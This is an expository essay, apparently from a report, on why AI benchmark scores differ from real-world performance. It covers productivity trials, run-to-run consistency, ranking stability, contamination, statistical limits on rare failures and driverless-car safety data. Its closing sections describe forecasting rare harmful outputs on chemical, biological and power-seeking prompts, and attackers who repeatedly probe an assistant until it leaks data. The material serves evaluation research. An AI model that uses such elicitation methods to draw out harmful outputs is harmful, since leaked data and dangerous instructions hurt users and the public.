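### Experienced programmers, and a result that did not last

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 expert programmers doing their normal work on large open-source projects, to which they had contributed for five years on average. The programmers listed real tasks, and for each of 246 tasks the researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI tools. The best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

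The programmers predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 24%, economists predicted 39%, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% interval: 2% to 39%). The raw difference was 34%, but the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% figure adjusts for this. Afterwards, the programmers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

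The researchers examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. For example, the programmers knew their projects very well, and the AI tools lacked much of that unwritten knowledge. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the code suggestions and spent time checking and repairing them. Becker and colleagues caution that AI might speed up work on small new projects or on unfamiliar code. METR (2025), which ran the trial, considered the finding that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up much more robust than the finding that AI slows programmers down.

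A follow-up trial (METR, 2026) suggests that the slowdown soon disappeared. It began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks and 57 programmers, ten of them from the original group. For those ten, tasks took 18% less time with AI (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new programmers, tasks took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither estimate falls inside the original trial's interval, although both new intervals overlap it.

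METR regards even these new figures as unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and the pay had fallen from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would probably have saved the most time. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the trial, supports this concern. It estimates a 6% speed-up across the whole sample but 12% on tasks that the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

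An interval from a trial in actual workplaces also has a limited scope. The original range of 2% to 39% describes experienced programmers using the tools of early 2025. The follow-up's intervals are further limited because they account for chance but not for the tasks that people held back.

### Doing the same task again

A benchmark score often comes from one run of each task, while a company may send an assistant the same kind of request thousands of times. If the two hypothetical assistants that both scored 85% answered every question five times, the one with an 85% chance on every question would get all five right on 44% of the questions, while the one whose results never vary would do so on 85%.

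*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) looked for differences of this kind in real systems. The Princeton group first studied 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and later reported on 15, including some from mid-2026. The group tested them on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for a general assistant, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. It kept only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

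The group ran every task five times. To measure consistency, it took the share of successful runs on each task, p, and averaged (2p − 1)² over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the system always passes or always fails, and 0 if it passes half the time. A task with four successes in five runs scores 0.36. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made some software tools fail.

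Consistency was low for all the models. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose considerably, while an overall reliability score improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when someone reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The most common rule violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which would be a concern for the billing firm.

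The group's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) explains that if an assistant always fails on the same tasks, a buyer can fix the problem or send those tasks to a person. But if it fails on different tasks from run to run, the buyer can't tell which ones to keep away from it.

Rabanser and colleagues compared test conditions and did not observe real users. A language model wrote the rewordings, and each benchmark used a single harness. The results show how much performance can vary while the tasks stay the same, but not how often customers would phrase their requests in ways that lower it.

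### Can anyone borrow these gaps?

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 examples from education, healthcare, software and law of AI systems that did well on standard measures but disappointed in use. In one, a hospital system for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, missed 67% of cases despite strong results in its developer's own tests. The paper also includes legal tools whose fluent answers contained fabricated or unverifiable citations.

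The cases help identify differences that the trials did not measure. Students may complete more exercises with AI help but be unable to do them alone a month later, which a test taken during the lesson would not reveal. A good average can also hide poor results for one group of patients. Mondal and Bhardwaj sort their cases into these two kinds of failure and a third, in which an easily measured quantity replaces the one people care about. For example, an evaluation may measure whether code passes its tests instead of whether it is secure.

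Mondal and Bhardwaj conclude that the gap is systematic. Their cases show that gaps occur in several fields, but not how often, because a collection of failures leaves out the systems that worked as well in use as in tests. Some cases also don't involve generative AI, the paper's subject. The sepsis system, for instance, predicts a risk from patient records.

The controlled studies have a milder form of the same problem, because they are expensive and researchers have more reason to run one where they already suspect a difference. METR studied how code is graded because it doubted that automated tests reflect a maintainer's standard. The average published gap is therefore probably larger than the typical gap. The studies also cover few settings: three programming projects, ten medical scenarios, one laboratory, and programmers working on open-source code.

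A gap measured on models from 2024 or 2025 may also have become smaller or larger since, depending on whether test scores or results in use improved faster. Success rates can rise quickly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often coding agents complete research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. The October figures ranged from 25% for writing the software that runs models to 79% for monitoring training runs.

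The billing firm therefore can't subtract 24 points from its 85% and call the result deployment accuracy. But it can copy METR's design by mixing the assistant's answers with experienced clerks' answers and asking a supervisor to mark them without knowing who wrote which. Suppose the supervisor accepts 72% of the assistant's answers and 80% of the clerks'. The assistant is then 8 points behind the clerks, even though it is 28 points short of full acceptance.

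## Are comparisons between systems safer than absolute scores?

If the billing firm's supervisor is unusually strict, both the assistant and the clerks lose marks, but the 8-point gap between them may still be about right. The same is true of two AI systems that take the same test, because subtracting one score from the other cancels any error that affects both equally. Errors that affect the systems differently remain, and picking the top scorer from many systems adds another error.

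### Two systems on the same questions

Suppose the firm tests a second assistant, B, on its 400 questions. B answers 328 correctly, or 82%, while the first assistant, A, answered 340. Question by question, the results are:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 308 | 32 |
| A wrong | 20 | 40 |

A leads by 3.0 points. The simplest way to calculate a margin of error is to treat the two scores as unrelated and combine their standard errors, √(1.8² + 1.9²) = 2.6 points, which gives a lead of 3.0 ± 5.1 points.

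This calculation does not account for both assistants answering the same questions. An unusually hard set would have lowered both scores. Miller therefore recommends a paired analysis, which subtracts B's score from A's on each question. The result is +1 on 32 questions, −1 on 20 and 0 on the other 348. These differences average 0.03, and their variance is 52/400 − 0.03², or 0.129. The standard error is √(0.129/400), or 1.8 points, so the paired result is 3.0 ± 3.5. Without pairing, the firm would need about 850 questions to get the same precision.

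The size of the improvement depends on r, the correlation between the two assistants' scores across questions:

SE² (paired) = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B

Here r is 0.53. If the two assistants' results on each question were unrelated, r would be zero and pairing would not help. A buyer who has only two published percentages can't calculate r, so Miller asks developers to publish the paired differences and correlations as well.

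Even the paired interval, from −0.5 to 6.5 points, includes zero. The evidence for A comes entirely from the 52 questions on which the assistants differ, which split 32 to 20 in A's favor. About one time in eight, 52 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point difference, the firm would need (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.129 / 0.03², or about 1,100 questions.

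### When the order survives new data

Pairing deals with random error. A comparison can also remove systematic error, the b in the earlier formula score = d + b + e. Subtracting B's score from A's gives

score_A − score_B = (d_A − d_B) + (b_A − b_B) + (e_A − e_B)

If the test is 5 points too easy for both assistants, the b terms cancel and the difference between the scores holds in real use, although neither score does. The order holds even if the b terms differ, as long as they differ by less than the true difference between the assistants.

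Computer vision researchers were the first to study this on a large scale, using ImageNet, a collection of photographs that systems sort into 1,000 categories. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) built a new test set by following the original procedure. The systems' accuracy dropped by 11% to 14%, but their order barely changed. The better systems also lost less. If years of tuning to the old test set had caused the drop, the later systems should have lost more.

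Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) ran a harder test in *ImageNot*, using deliberately different pictures. They chose 1,000 categories that ImageNet doesn't contain, selected web images by their captions without anyone checking the labels, and trained nine well-known network designs from scratch. The weakest design fell from 57% accuracy on ImageNet to about 40% on the new images, and the strongest fell from 85% to about 60%, but the ranking of all nine stayed the same. Because they retrained each network on the new images, the result shows that the better designs were still better on new data, but not that an already trained system would keep its rank.

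LAIONet keeps ImageNet's categories but selects images by their captions. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt found that systems already trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on LAIONet. They suggest that ImageNet's pictures are unusually stereotypical because people chose them by looking at them. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that the systems' rankings were again stable.

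### Language models agree less

Most of the ImageNet systems were trained on the same images. Language model developers choose their own training data and often keep it secret, so one model may have had more training than another on the kind of task in a given test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this from cheating, in which a model is trained on the test items themselves. Training on similar tasks still confounds comparisons between models.

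*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's tau. This is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.52, so two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of pairs. The figure for two mathematics benchmarks was only slightly higher, at 0.55. When the researchers first gave every model the same training for each benchmark, the average rose to 0.76, or about 88% of pairs.

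*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) reports a similar result, using a method that needs only one question with a known answer. Models ranked quite differently on two sets of mathematics problems until every model had practised. Practice also nearly eliminated an average 27-point gap between basic models and versions that developers had tuned for reasoning.

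Equal preparation makes sense for a researcher who wants to know which model has the most potential, or for a company that will train the model further. The billing firm is buying a finished assistant, so the lower agreement figure is the relevant one. Zhang and colleagues accept that testing models as released is still useful for this purpose. The models they tested were also fairly small, with at most 14 billion parameters.

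Model rankings seem to hold up better when a test is revised than when the task changes. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) compared four tests of common sense with cleaned-up or reworded versions. The order of 23 models stayed much the same on three of the four. But after controlling for model size and general ability, the benchmarks consistently helped predict performance on only a few of eight related tasks, such as understanding what someone falsely believes. Some of these tasks had fewer than 100 items.

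*RehearsalBench* (2026) compares a benchmark ranking of models with how well they forecast what happened after real changes at companies. Across 12 models, the rank correlation was 0.92, where 1 means identical order. Ranking by benchmark score put the better forecaster first in 89% of pairs, compared with 67% for ranking by price. This is encouraging, but the 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.50 to 0.92, and leaving out two changes at US banks lowers the correlation to 0.73.

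### How the order can reverse

In the billing test, B answers 86% of routine questions correctly and 70% of disputes, compared with 93% and 61% for A. The better assistant therefore depends on how many disputes there are:

| Share of disputes | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (the test) | 85% | 82% |
| 44% | 79% | 79% |
| 50% | 77% | 78% |
| 75% | 69% | 74% |

If half of the customers' questions are disputes, the test overstates A's score by 8 points but B's by only 4. This 4-point difference in b turns A's 3-point lead into a 1-point deficit. A firm that knows its own mix can reweight both scores, but it would still be unsure which system handles disputes better. The test has only 100 disputes, so B's 9-point advantage on them has an unpaired margin of error of 13 points.

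*FormInv* (2026) reports that the ranking of nine models on reworded mathematics questions depended on the type of rewording. When the rewording changed the order of a comparison, GPT-4o tied for first with no failures, and Claude Sonnet came seventh with a 16.7% failure rate. When it spelled out a definition, Sonnet came third with 6% and GPT-4o seventh with 10%. Some types of rewording had only about 25 questions, so the exact places are uncertain.

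Comparisons are least reliable when models' scores are close. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) examined pairs of models whose scores were within one percentage point of each other. On WinoGrande, a common-sense test, about a third of these pairs changed order when the researchers scored them on a selected half of the questions. Overall rankings on the other four benchmarks stayed stable, but close pairs were again the most likely to switch. A high rank correlation across a whole leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that the order of its top two models is reliable.

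The scoring method can matter as much as the questions. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compares two cybersecurity benchmarks in which models rate the severity of software flaws on the same standard scale. Their rankings of ten models agreed only weakly (tau = 0.29), and some models moved by five places. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) similarly found that rankings of agents that speed up software depend strongly on the scoring rule.

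Users can also reverse a ranking by changing how they write. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) splits the effect of replacing a model into the difference between the two models on the messages people send now and the new model's gain or loss when people adjust their messages to it. Suppose B is 3 points worse than A on the firm's current messages, but its replies lead customers to include their account number, which raises its accuracy by 5 points. B is then 2 points better than A in use. A test that gives both assistants the same messages can't detect this gain, and a paired analysis would only estimate the 3-point difference more precisely.

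### The best of many

Suppose the firm tests 20 assistants instead of two, and all of them have a true accuracy of 85%. Their scores will still differ by chance, and the firm will pick the highest. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard error of 1.8 points, the winner's score will be about 3.3 points too high on average, even if every test is run correctly.

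The overstatement is smaller when the assistants answer the same questions, because some of their luck is shared. If every pair has a correlation of 0.53, as A and B did, the overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − 0.53), which reduces it to about 2.3 points. It is also smaller if some of the assistants are so clearly worse that they have no real chance of winning.

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates this "winner's curse" on 14 benchmarks. For SWE-bench Verified, the researchers draw 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and rank all 173 systems on them. They then measure how far the winner's score on the draw exceeds its score on the full benchmark. They repeat this 5,000 times, average the excess, and scale it down because the full set of 500 tasks has less random error than a draw of 268.

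They estimated that the leading score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. That is small compared with the gaps between tests and real use, but large compared with the margins by which systems take the lead. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues placed 13 systems in a leading group whose order could not be determined from the test results. Across all 14 benchmarks, the correction ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and was largest on a test of only 50 tasks.

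To check the method, the researchers chose winners using half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The winners' scores were off by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 points after it. A buyer can do something similar by testing the chosen system again on new questions, since luck on the first set doesn't help it on the second.

Selective reporting is harder to correct because outsiders can't see the unpublished results. A developer who tests 20 versions of a model and publishes only the best gets the same 2 or 3 extra points. A rival who tested one version doesn't, so the error doesn't cancel in a comparison. Xu and colleagues list selective reporting as another source of bias, but their method can't measure it because it covers only published entries.

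### Reused and leaked questions

A public test set can also influence the systems developers build, because developers keep changes that raise the score, even if some of them help only on that test. The ImageNet re-creation found little sign of this, but recent coding agents seem to show more of it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeated an experiment that slightly alters 89 familiar programming tasks, for example by requiring lowercase filenames. The success rate of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and that of Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Kimi stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 8 points to 5.5. The altered tasks may also be somewhat harder, so adaptation to the test may not explain the whole drop.

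Contamination is more direct, because the test items themselves are in the training data. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched DCLM-baseline, a large public collection of training text, and classed 27.7% of the questions in MMLU as contaminated. That shows how easily a model could have seen the questions, but not how much its score gained. In a demonstration, *CoEval* (2026) made a very small model memorise 200 science questions. The small model scored 100% on them, ahead of GPT-4o mini's 84.5%, but on 100 new questions it fell behind, with 74% to GPT-4o mini's 81%.

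Researchers disagree about whether contamination often changes real rankings. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared 47 public models on original and reworded versions of the same questions, since a model that has memorised a question should do worse when the wording changes. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Only three of 188 model-benchmark pairs showed a clear advantage that other models didn't share. One model that researchers had deliberately trained on test questions fell 17 places, which shows that the method could detect contamination.

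Xiao and Cheng conclude that contamination mostly raises all scores together. But their method can't detect an advantage that every model shares, so the finding supports the rankings and doesn't show whether the scores themselves are free of contamination. The models they tested were also fairly old, from families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5.

Newer models may differ more in which test questions were in their training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* let four base models (models without the later training that turns them into assistants) continue writing after they had answered a test question. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, compared with 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. When the researchers marked every leaked item as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from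 85.2% to 68.6%, and it dropped from first to last of the four.

That correction is too harsh, because ERNIE could probably have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. If it would have earned more than about 70% of the lost points without seeing the answers, it would still have come first. Nobody knows that share, so the original ranking is unreliable too. Xiao and Cheng's result is good evidence about the models they tested, but a buyer can't assume that the latest models have all seen the same amount of a test.

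Comparisons between two versions of one model have the same problem. On 9 of 63 tasks in a command-line benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro's output included rules from the hidden tests that weren't in its instructions. Its predecessor's output did so on one task. Some of the newer version's improvement on such a benchmark may therefore come from information about the tests.

Giving every model the same training before a test would reduce the advantage of practicing privately for it. *Leaderboard Incentives* proves that, under mild conditions, this would lead developers to a stable outcome in which the ranking reflects the models' underlying quality. In the paper's analysis, current benchmarks have no stable outcome.

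### Who can manage with a ranking?

Salaudeen and Hardt argue that stable rankings are enough for a benchmark to track research progress. A researcher with a new network design wants to know whether it beats the old one, and on ImageNet the answer was usually the same whichever pictures people used. Salaudeen and Hardt apply the argument only to tracking progress and warn against extending it to measuring a model's capabilities. The argument is also weaker for language models, whose rankings agree less, and for claims to have beaten a record by half a point.

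A deployer has to decide whether to use any of the systems. Suppose the firm requires at least 80% accuracy and half of its customers' questions are disputes. Based on the test results, A would get 77% and B 78%, so the firm should reject both, regardless of which is better. If both were good enough but B cost half as much, the firm would need to know how many more errors B makes and what those errors cost, and a ranking doesn't include either.

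If the firm already knows how well one system performs in use, a comparison can help estimate how well the other would perform. Suppose B is in service and supervisors accept 74% of its answers. Adding A's 3-point lead on the test gives an estimate of 77% for A. This assumes that the test is too easy for both assistants by the same amount. If half of the questions are disputes, A is actually 1 point behind B, and the estimate is 4 points too high.

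## Can a test put a limit on rare failures?

When the billing assistant gives a wrong due date, a clerk can correct it. Showing one customer another customer's bank details is much more serious, and even one such leak in 1,000 answers would be too many. Even if none of the assistant's 400 test answers contained a leak, its leak rate could still be that high, because an assistant that leaks once in 1,000 answers would get through 400 without a leak 67% of the time.

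### No failures in n trials

Let p be the chance of a leak in one answer. If the trials are independent, the chance of no leaks in n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1%, a clean test of 400 questions would happen only 1.8% of the time, so a clean result is good evidence against a rate that high. With p at 0.2%, it would happen 45% of the time. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which a clean test has a 5% chance:

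(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 400 trials the limit is 0.75%. The limit can be approximated as 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons for samples of more than 30. A surgeon who has lost none of 50 patients can rule out a death rate above about 6%, but not one of 4%. This limit is one-sided, whereas the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, which makes its upper limit about 3.7/n.

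If the vendor sells the assistant to many companies and it answers a million questions a day, a limit of 0.75% allows for up to about 7,500 leaks a day, though the true number could be zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such an upper limit in later calculations out of caution can backfire. For example, a buyer who compares two assistants by their upper limits will favour the one with more trials, even if neither has ever leaked.

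To support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the vendor needs about 300,000 trials without a leak, and even that rate would allow ten leaks a day. A system that meets this limit can still fail the test. If the true rate is 1 in 200,000, half the permitted rate, the chance of 300,000 trials without a leak is only 22%. At 1 in a million, it is 74%. A test that allows one leak needs about 474,000 trials to support the same claim.

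### What the limit assumes

The trials have to resemble real use. If leaks happen mainly when two customers share a name, and the firm's staff never wrote a question about such a pair, the 400 clean answers put no limit on leaks in real use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, make the same point about ordinary software. A program's reliability depends on where people use it, and they knew of no way to calculate its reliability in one environment from tests in another. The trials must also be independent. If the 400 questions are four about each of 100 accounts, as in the earlier example, the limit could rise to 3%.

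The limit of 3/n assumes that the grader detects every failure. If it misses half of the leaks, the chance that it reports a leak in any one answer is p/2, and solving (1 − p/2)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a limit of about 6/n. A clean test of 400 questions is then consistent with a leak rate as high as 1.5%, or 15,000 leaks a day at a million uses a day, and the vendor needs 600,000 clean trials to support a rate below 1 in 100,000. For a grader that detects a share s of the failures, the limit is about 3/(sn). If the grader never detects some type of leak, such as an address in the middle of a long summary, s is zero for that type and no number of trials will produce a limit.

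The firm can estimate s by planting leaks among the answers. If the grader catches all 20 planted leaks, s could still be as low as 86%, by the same calculation as before, and real leaks may be harder to spot than planted ones. False alarms are also a problem in large tests. A grader that wrongly reports a leak in one of every 1,000 answers will produce about 300 false alarms in 300,000 trials, and someone has to check each one.

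Finally, the system must stay the same. Suppose a leak occurs on trial 250,000 and the vendor rewrites the instructions to prevent it. The vendor can't discard that failure and keep counting, because the new instructions may cause a different leak. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make software less reliable by any amount, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be another long run without failures.

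Repeated fixing also has diminishing returns, because testers tend to find the faults that cause failures most often first. In one command-and-control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

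### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft and nuclear reactors long before anyone tested chatbots. A common requirement in civil aviation was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, according to Littlewood and Strigini, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

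Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated that a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or over a million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, but one failure is too few for a good estimate of the failure rate.

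Their calculation gives a shorter wait for software that receives inputs rarely but can process them quickly. If the software receives one input a month in use and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 16 days. A language model is closer to this case than a flight controller is, because a vendor can run many copies at once without waiting for customers to write in. But Butler and Finelli also note that testers must decide whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, said that faster computers had made very large tests feasible, and that the main doubt was now whether the test equipment and the procedure for judging outputs could be trusted.

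Could other evidence replace some of the trials? In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini put this question in terms of the observer's prior. For an observer with no useful prior knowledge, the chance that a program which has run for time t₀ without failing will run for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

An observer relying on the test alone who sees 1,000 failure-free hours can expect an even chance of another 1,000. To have an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the observer would first need to see a billion. Someone who tests for 1,000 hours and claims an even chance of a million must have believed nearly as much before the test began, and needs good reasons for that belief.

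A developer's record is only modest evidence that a new product will meet the requirement. If all nine of a developer's earlier products met it, an observer who started with no opinion would give the tenth a 10/11 chance, or 91%, of doing so. Even this holds only if the new product is like the old ones.

Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the system around the software so that nobody has to rely on an extremely low failure rate. At the time, British nuclear guidelines did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate protection. The billing firm could add a simple program that blocks any message containing an account number that isn't the customer's own. But the firm shouldn't multiply the two failure rates to estimate how often both would fail, because in experiments, separately written programs often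 failed on the same difficult inputs.

The lowest failure rate that anyone can support depends on the system, the evidence and how much testing they can do. Littlewood and Strigini reject the claim, which some later writers drew from the 1993 paper, that no one can support a rate below 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000.

### Driverless cars

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure calculation to cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would require about 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected, and would take the same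 fleet 400 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles are enough to put a useful limit on the injury rate.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone couldn't establish an autonomous vehicle's safety before release. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a mailing list for safety engineers, describes later work on how much driving adds to the confidence developers already have, since nobody would build such a car without many precautions. According to the post, best-case calculations are still useful because people continue to claim great safety on far too little evidence.

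Waymo says its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is close to the 275 million in the calculation, but the cars drove those miles while carrying passengers, and the calculation requires no deaths and a constant failure rate. The best evidence so far is about types of crash that are more common than fatal ones. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers would have had (95% interval 87% to 99%), and 91% fewer in which an airbag deployed (76% to 98%).

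*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), also found a lower crash rate, with 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% below the rate for human drivers. The 95% interval for that reduction is roughly 60% to 76%, which accounts for random variation in the count but not for uncertainty about which crashes belong in it. People don't report about half of their crashes, while companies had to report even scrapes, so the researchers judged from each report whether an ordinary driver would have called the police. They kept only 22% of 736 crashes reported by various companies.

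Waymo's data up to March 2026 also contain real examples of zero failures. Waymo reports 100% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries in three cities. The rule of three shows how different the evidence behind these identical figures is:

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | Chance of none at the human rate | Upper limit on Waymo's rate, relative to the human rate |
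|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 51.8 | 7.8 | 0.04% | 39% |
| Austin | 15.8 | 2.7 | 7% | 112% |
| Atlanta | 5.4 | 1.2 | 29% | 242% |

In Los Angeles, the clean record is strong evidence that the cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had no serious crashes over the same distance 29% of the time, and the record there doesn't rule out a rate for the cars more than twice the human rate. The table also assumes that Waymo identified every serious crash. Waymo relies on police reports to identify them, and classes a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time.

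### Forecasting from the worst queries

A count of failures treats every clean answer alike, so after a single trial it usually can't distinguish a question that produces a leak 1% of the time from one that never does. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this difference in leak probability to forecast failures that haven't happened yet in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

They first estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They can do this by sampling many responses, or more cheaply by calculating the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful response. They then take the ten queries with the highest probabilities and fit a curve to them. If Q(n) is the probability that only one query in n exceeds, the curve is

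−ln Q(n) = C / nᵏ

The ten queries determine C and k. Under this formula, −ln Q shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. If only one query in 1,000 has an elicitation probability above 0.1%, −ln Q is 6.9. With a factor of 0.6, −ln Q would fall to 4.1 at one query in 10,000, so one query in 10,000 would have a probability above 1.6%. At one in 100,000, −ln Q would be 2.5 and the probability 8.3%. So even if the model almost never misbehaved in a test of 1,000 queries, the formula could predict that a few queries in a much larger set will make it misbehave fairly often.

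The formula comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the largest values in big samples from many distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution. They give reasons to expect it here but don't prove it.

For the main test, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The Gumbel method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some missed by much more, so the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and the simpler method's forecasts were too low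 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole responses and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether any query would succeed more than half the time. They also tried it on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, giving the model 100,000 different sets of instructions. When no instructions in the sample had made the model prefer the bad option, the forecasts of that option's highest probability were off by 14 percentage points on average.

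The method replaces a large number of trials with an assumption about the shape of the curve. A fit to ten queries depends heavily on which queries were sampled, and a small sample may not reach the part of the distribution where the formula holds. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts only for sets up to 1,000 times as large as the sample, whereas a popular model receives billions of queries, and they don't give intervals for their forecasts. They also drew both sets of queries from the same source. If the billing test contains no customers with the same name, its ten worst questions can't show how often such customers cause leaks.

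### People who search for failures

Each of these calculations treats the inputs as random draws, as if users came across failures by accident. But someone who wants a failure chooses the inputs, studies the responses and tries again. If customers write at random, the assistant might leak about once per million messages. Once an attacker finds a message that causes a leak and posts it online, that message could make up most of what some users send. The failure rate then depends on who is using the assistant and what they know, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

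An attacker who learns nothing from earlier attempts can still succeed by making many of them. If each attempt has an independent chance p of working, about 3/p attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success, which is the rule of three in reverse. If a vendor has shown that leaks occur less than once in 100,000 answers, the true rate could still be high enough that 300,000 attempts would have about a 95% chance of producing one, and a computer program can send that many. Jones and colleagues similarly found that many queries, each with a tiny chance of eliciting a harmful response, can add up to a high chance of at least one. They simulated attackers who didn't adapt to the model's responses, though real attackers may.

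Developers therefore also run stress tests, in which people or programs deliberately look for inputs that cause failures. Finding one proves that the failure is possible and gives the developer an example to fix. It doesn't show how often the failure would happen in ordinary use, because a search can turn up inputs that no customer would write. If the search finds nothing, the searchers may have looked in the wrong place or stopped too early. Littlewood and Strigini likewise saw software stress testing more as a way to find faults than as a way to measure reliability.

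The result of a stress test therefore describes a particular search, such as "two specialists with access to the account tools found no leak in 40 hours". Jones and colleagues show that forecasts can help plan such a search. They used their method to choose between a cheap model that could write many attacks and a more capable one that could write fewer for the same money. The method picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, it was right 79% of the time. These forecasts estimate what more attacks from the same two models would achieve, so they don't limit what an attacker with a different method could achieve.

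## Can a developer forecast behaviour in deployment before release?

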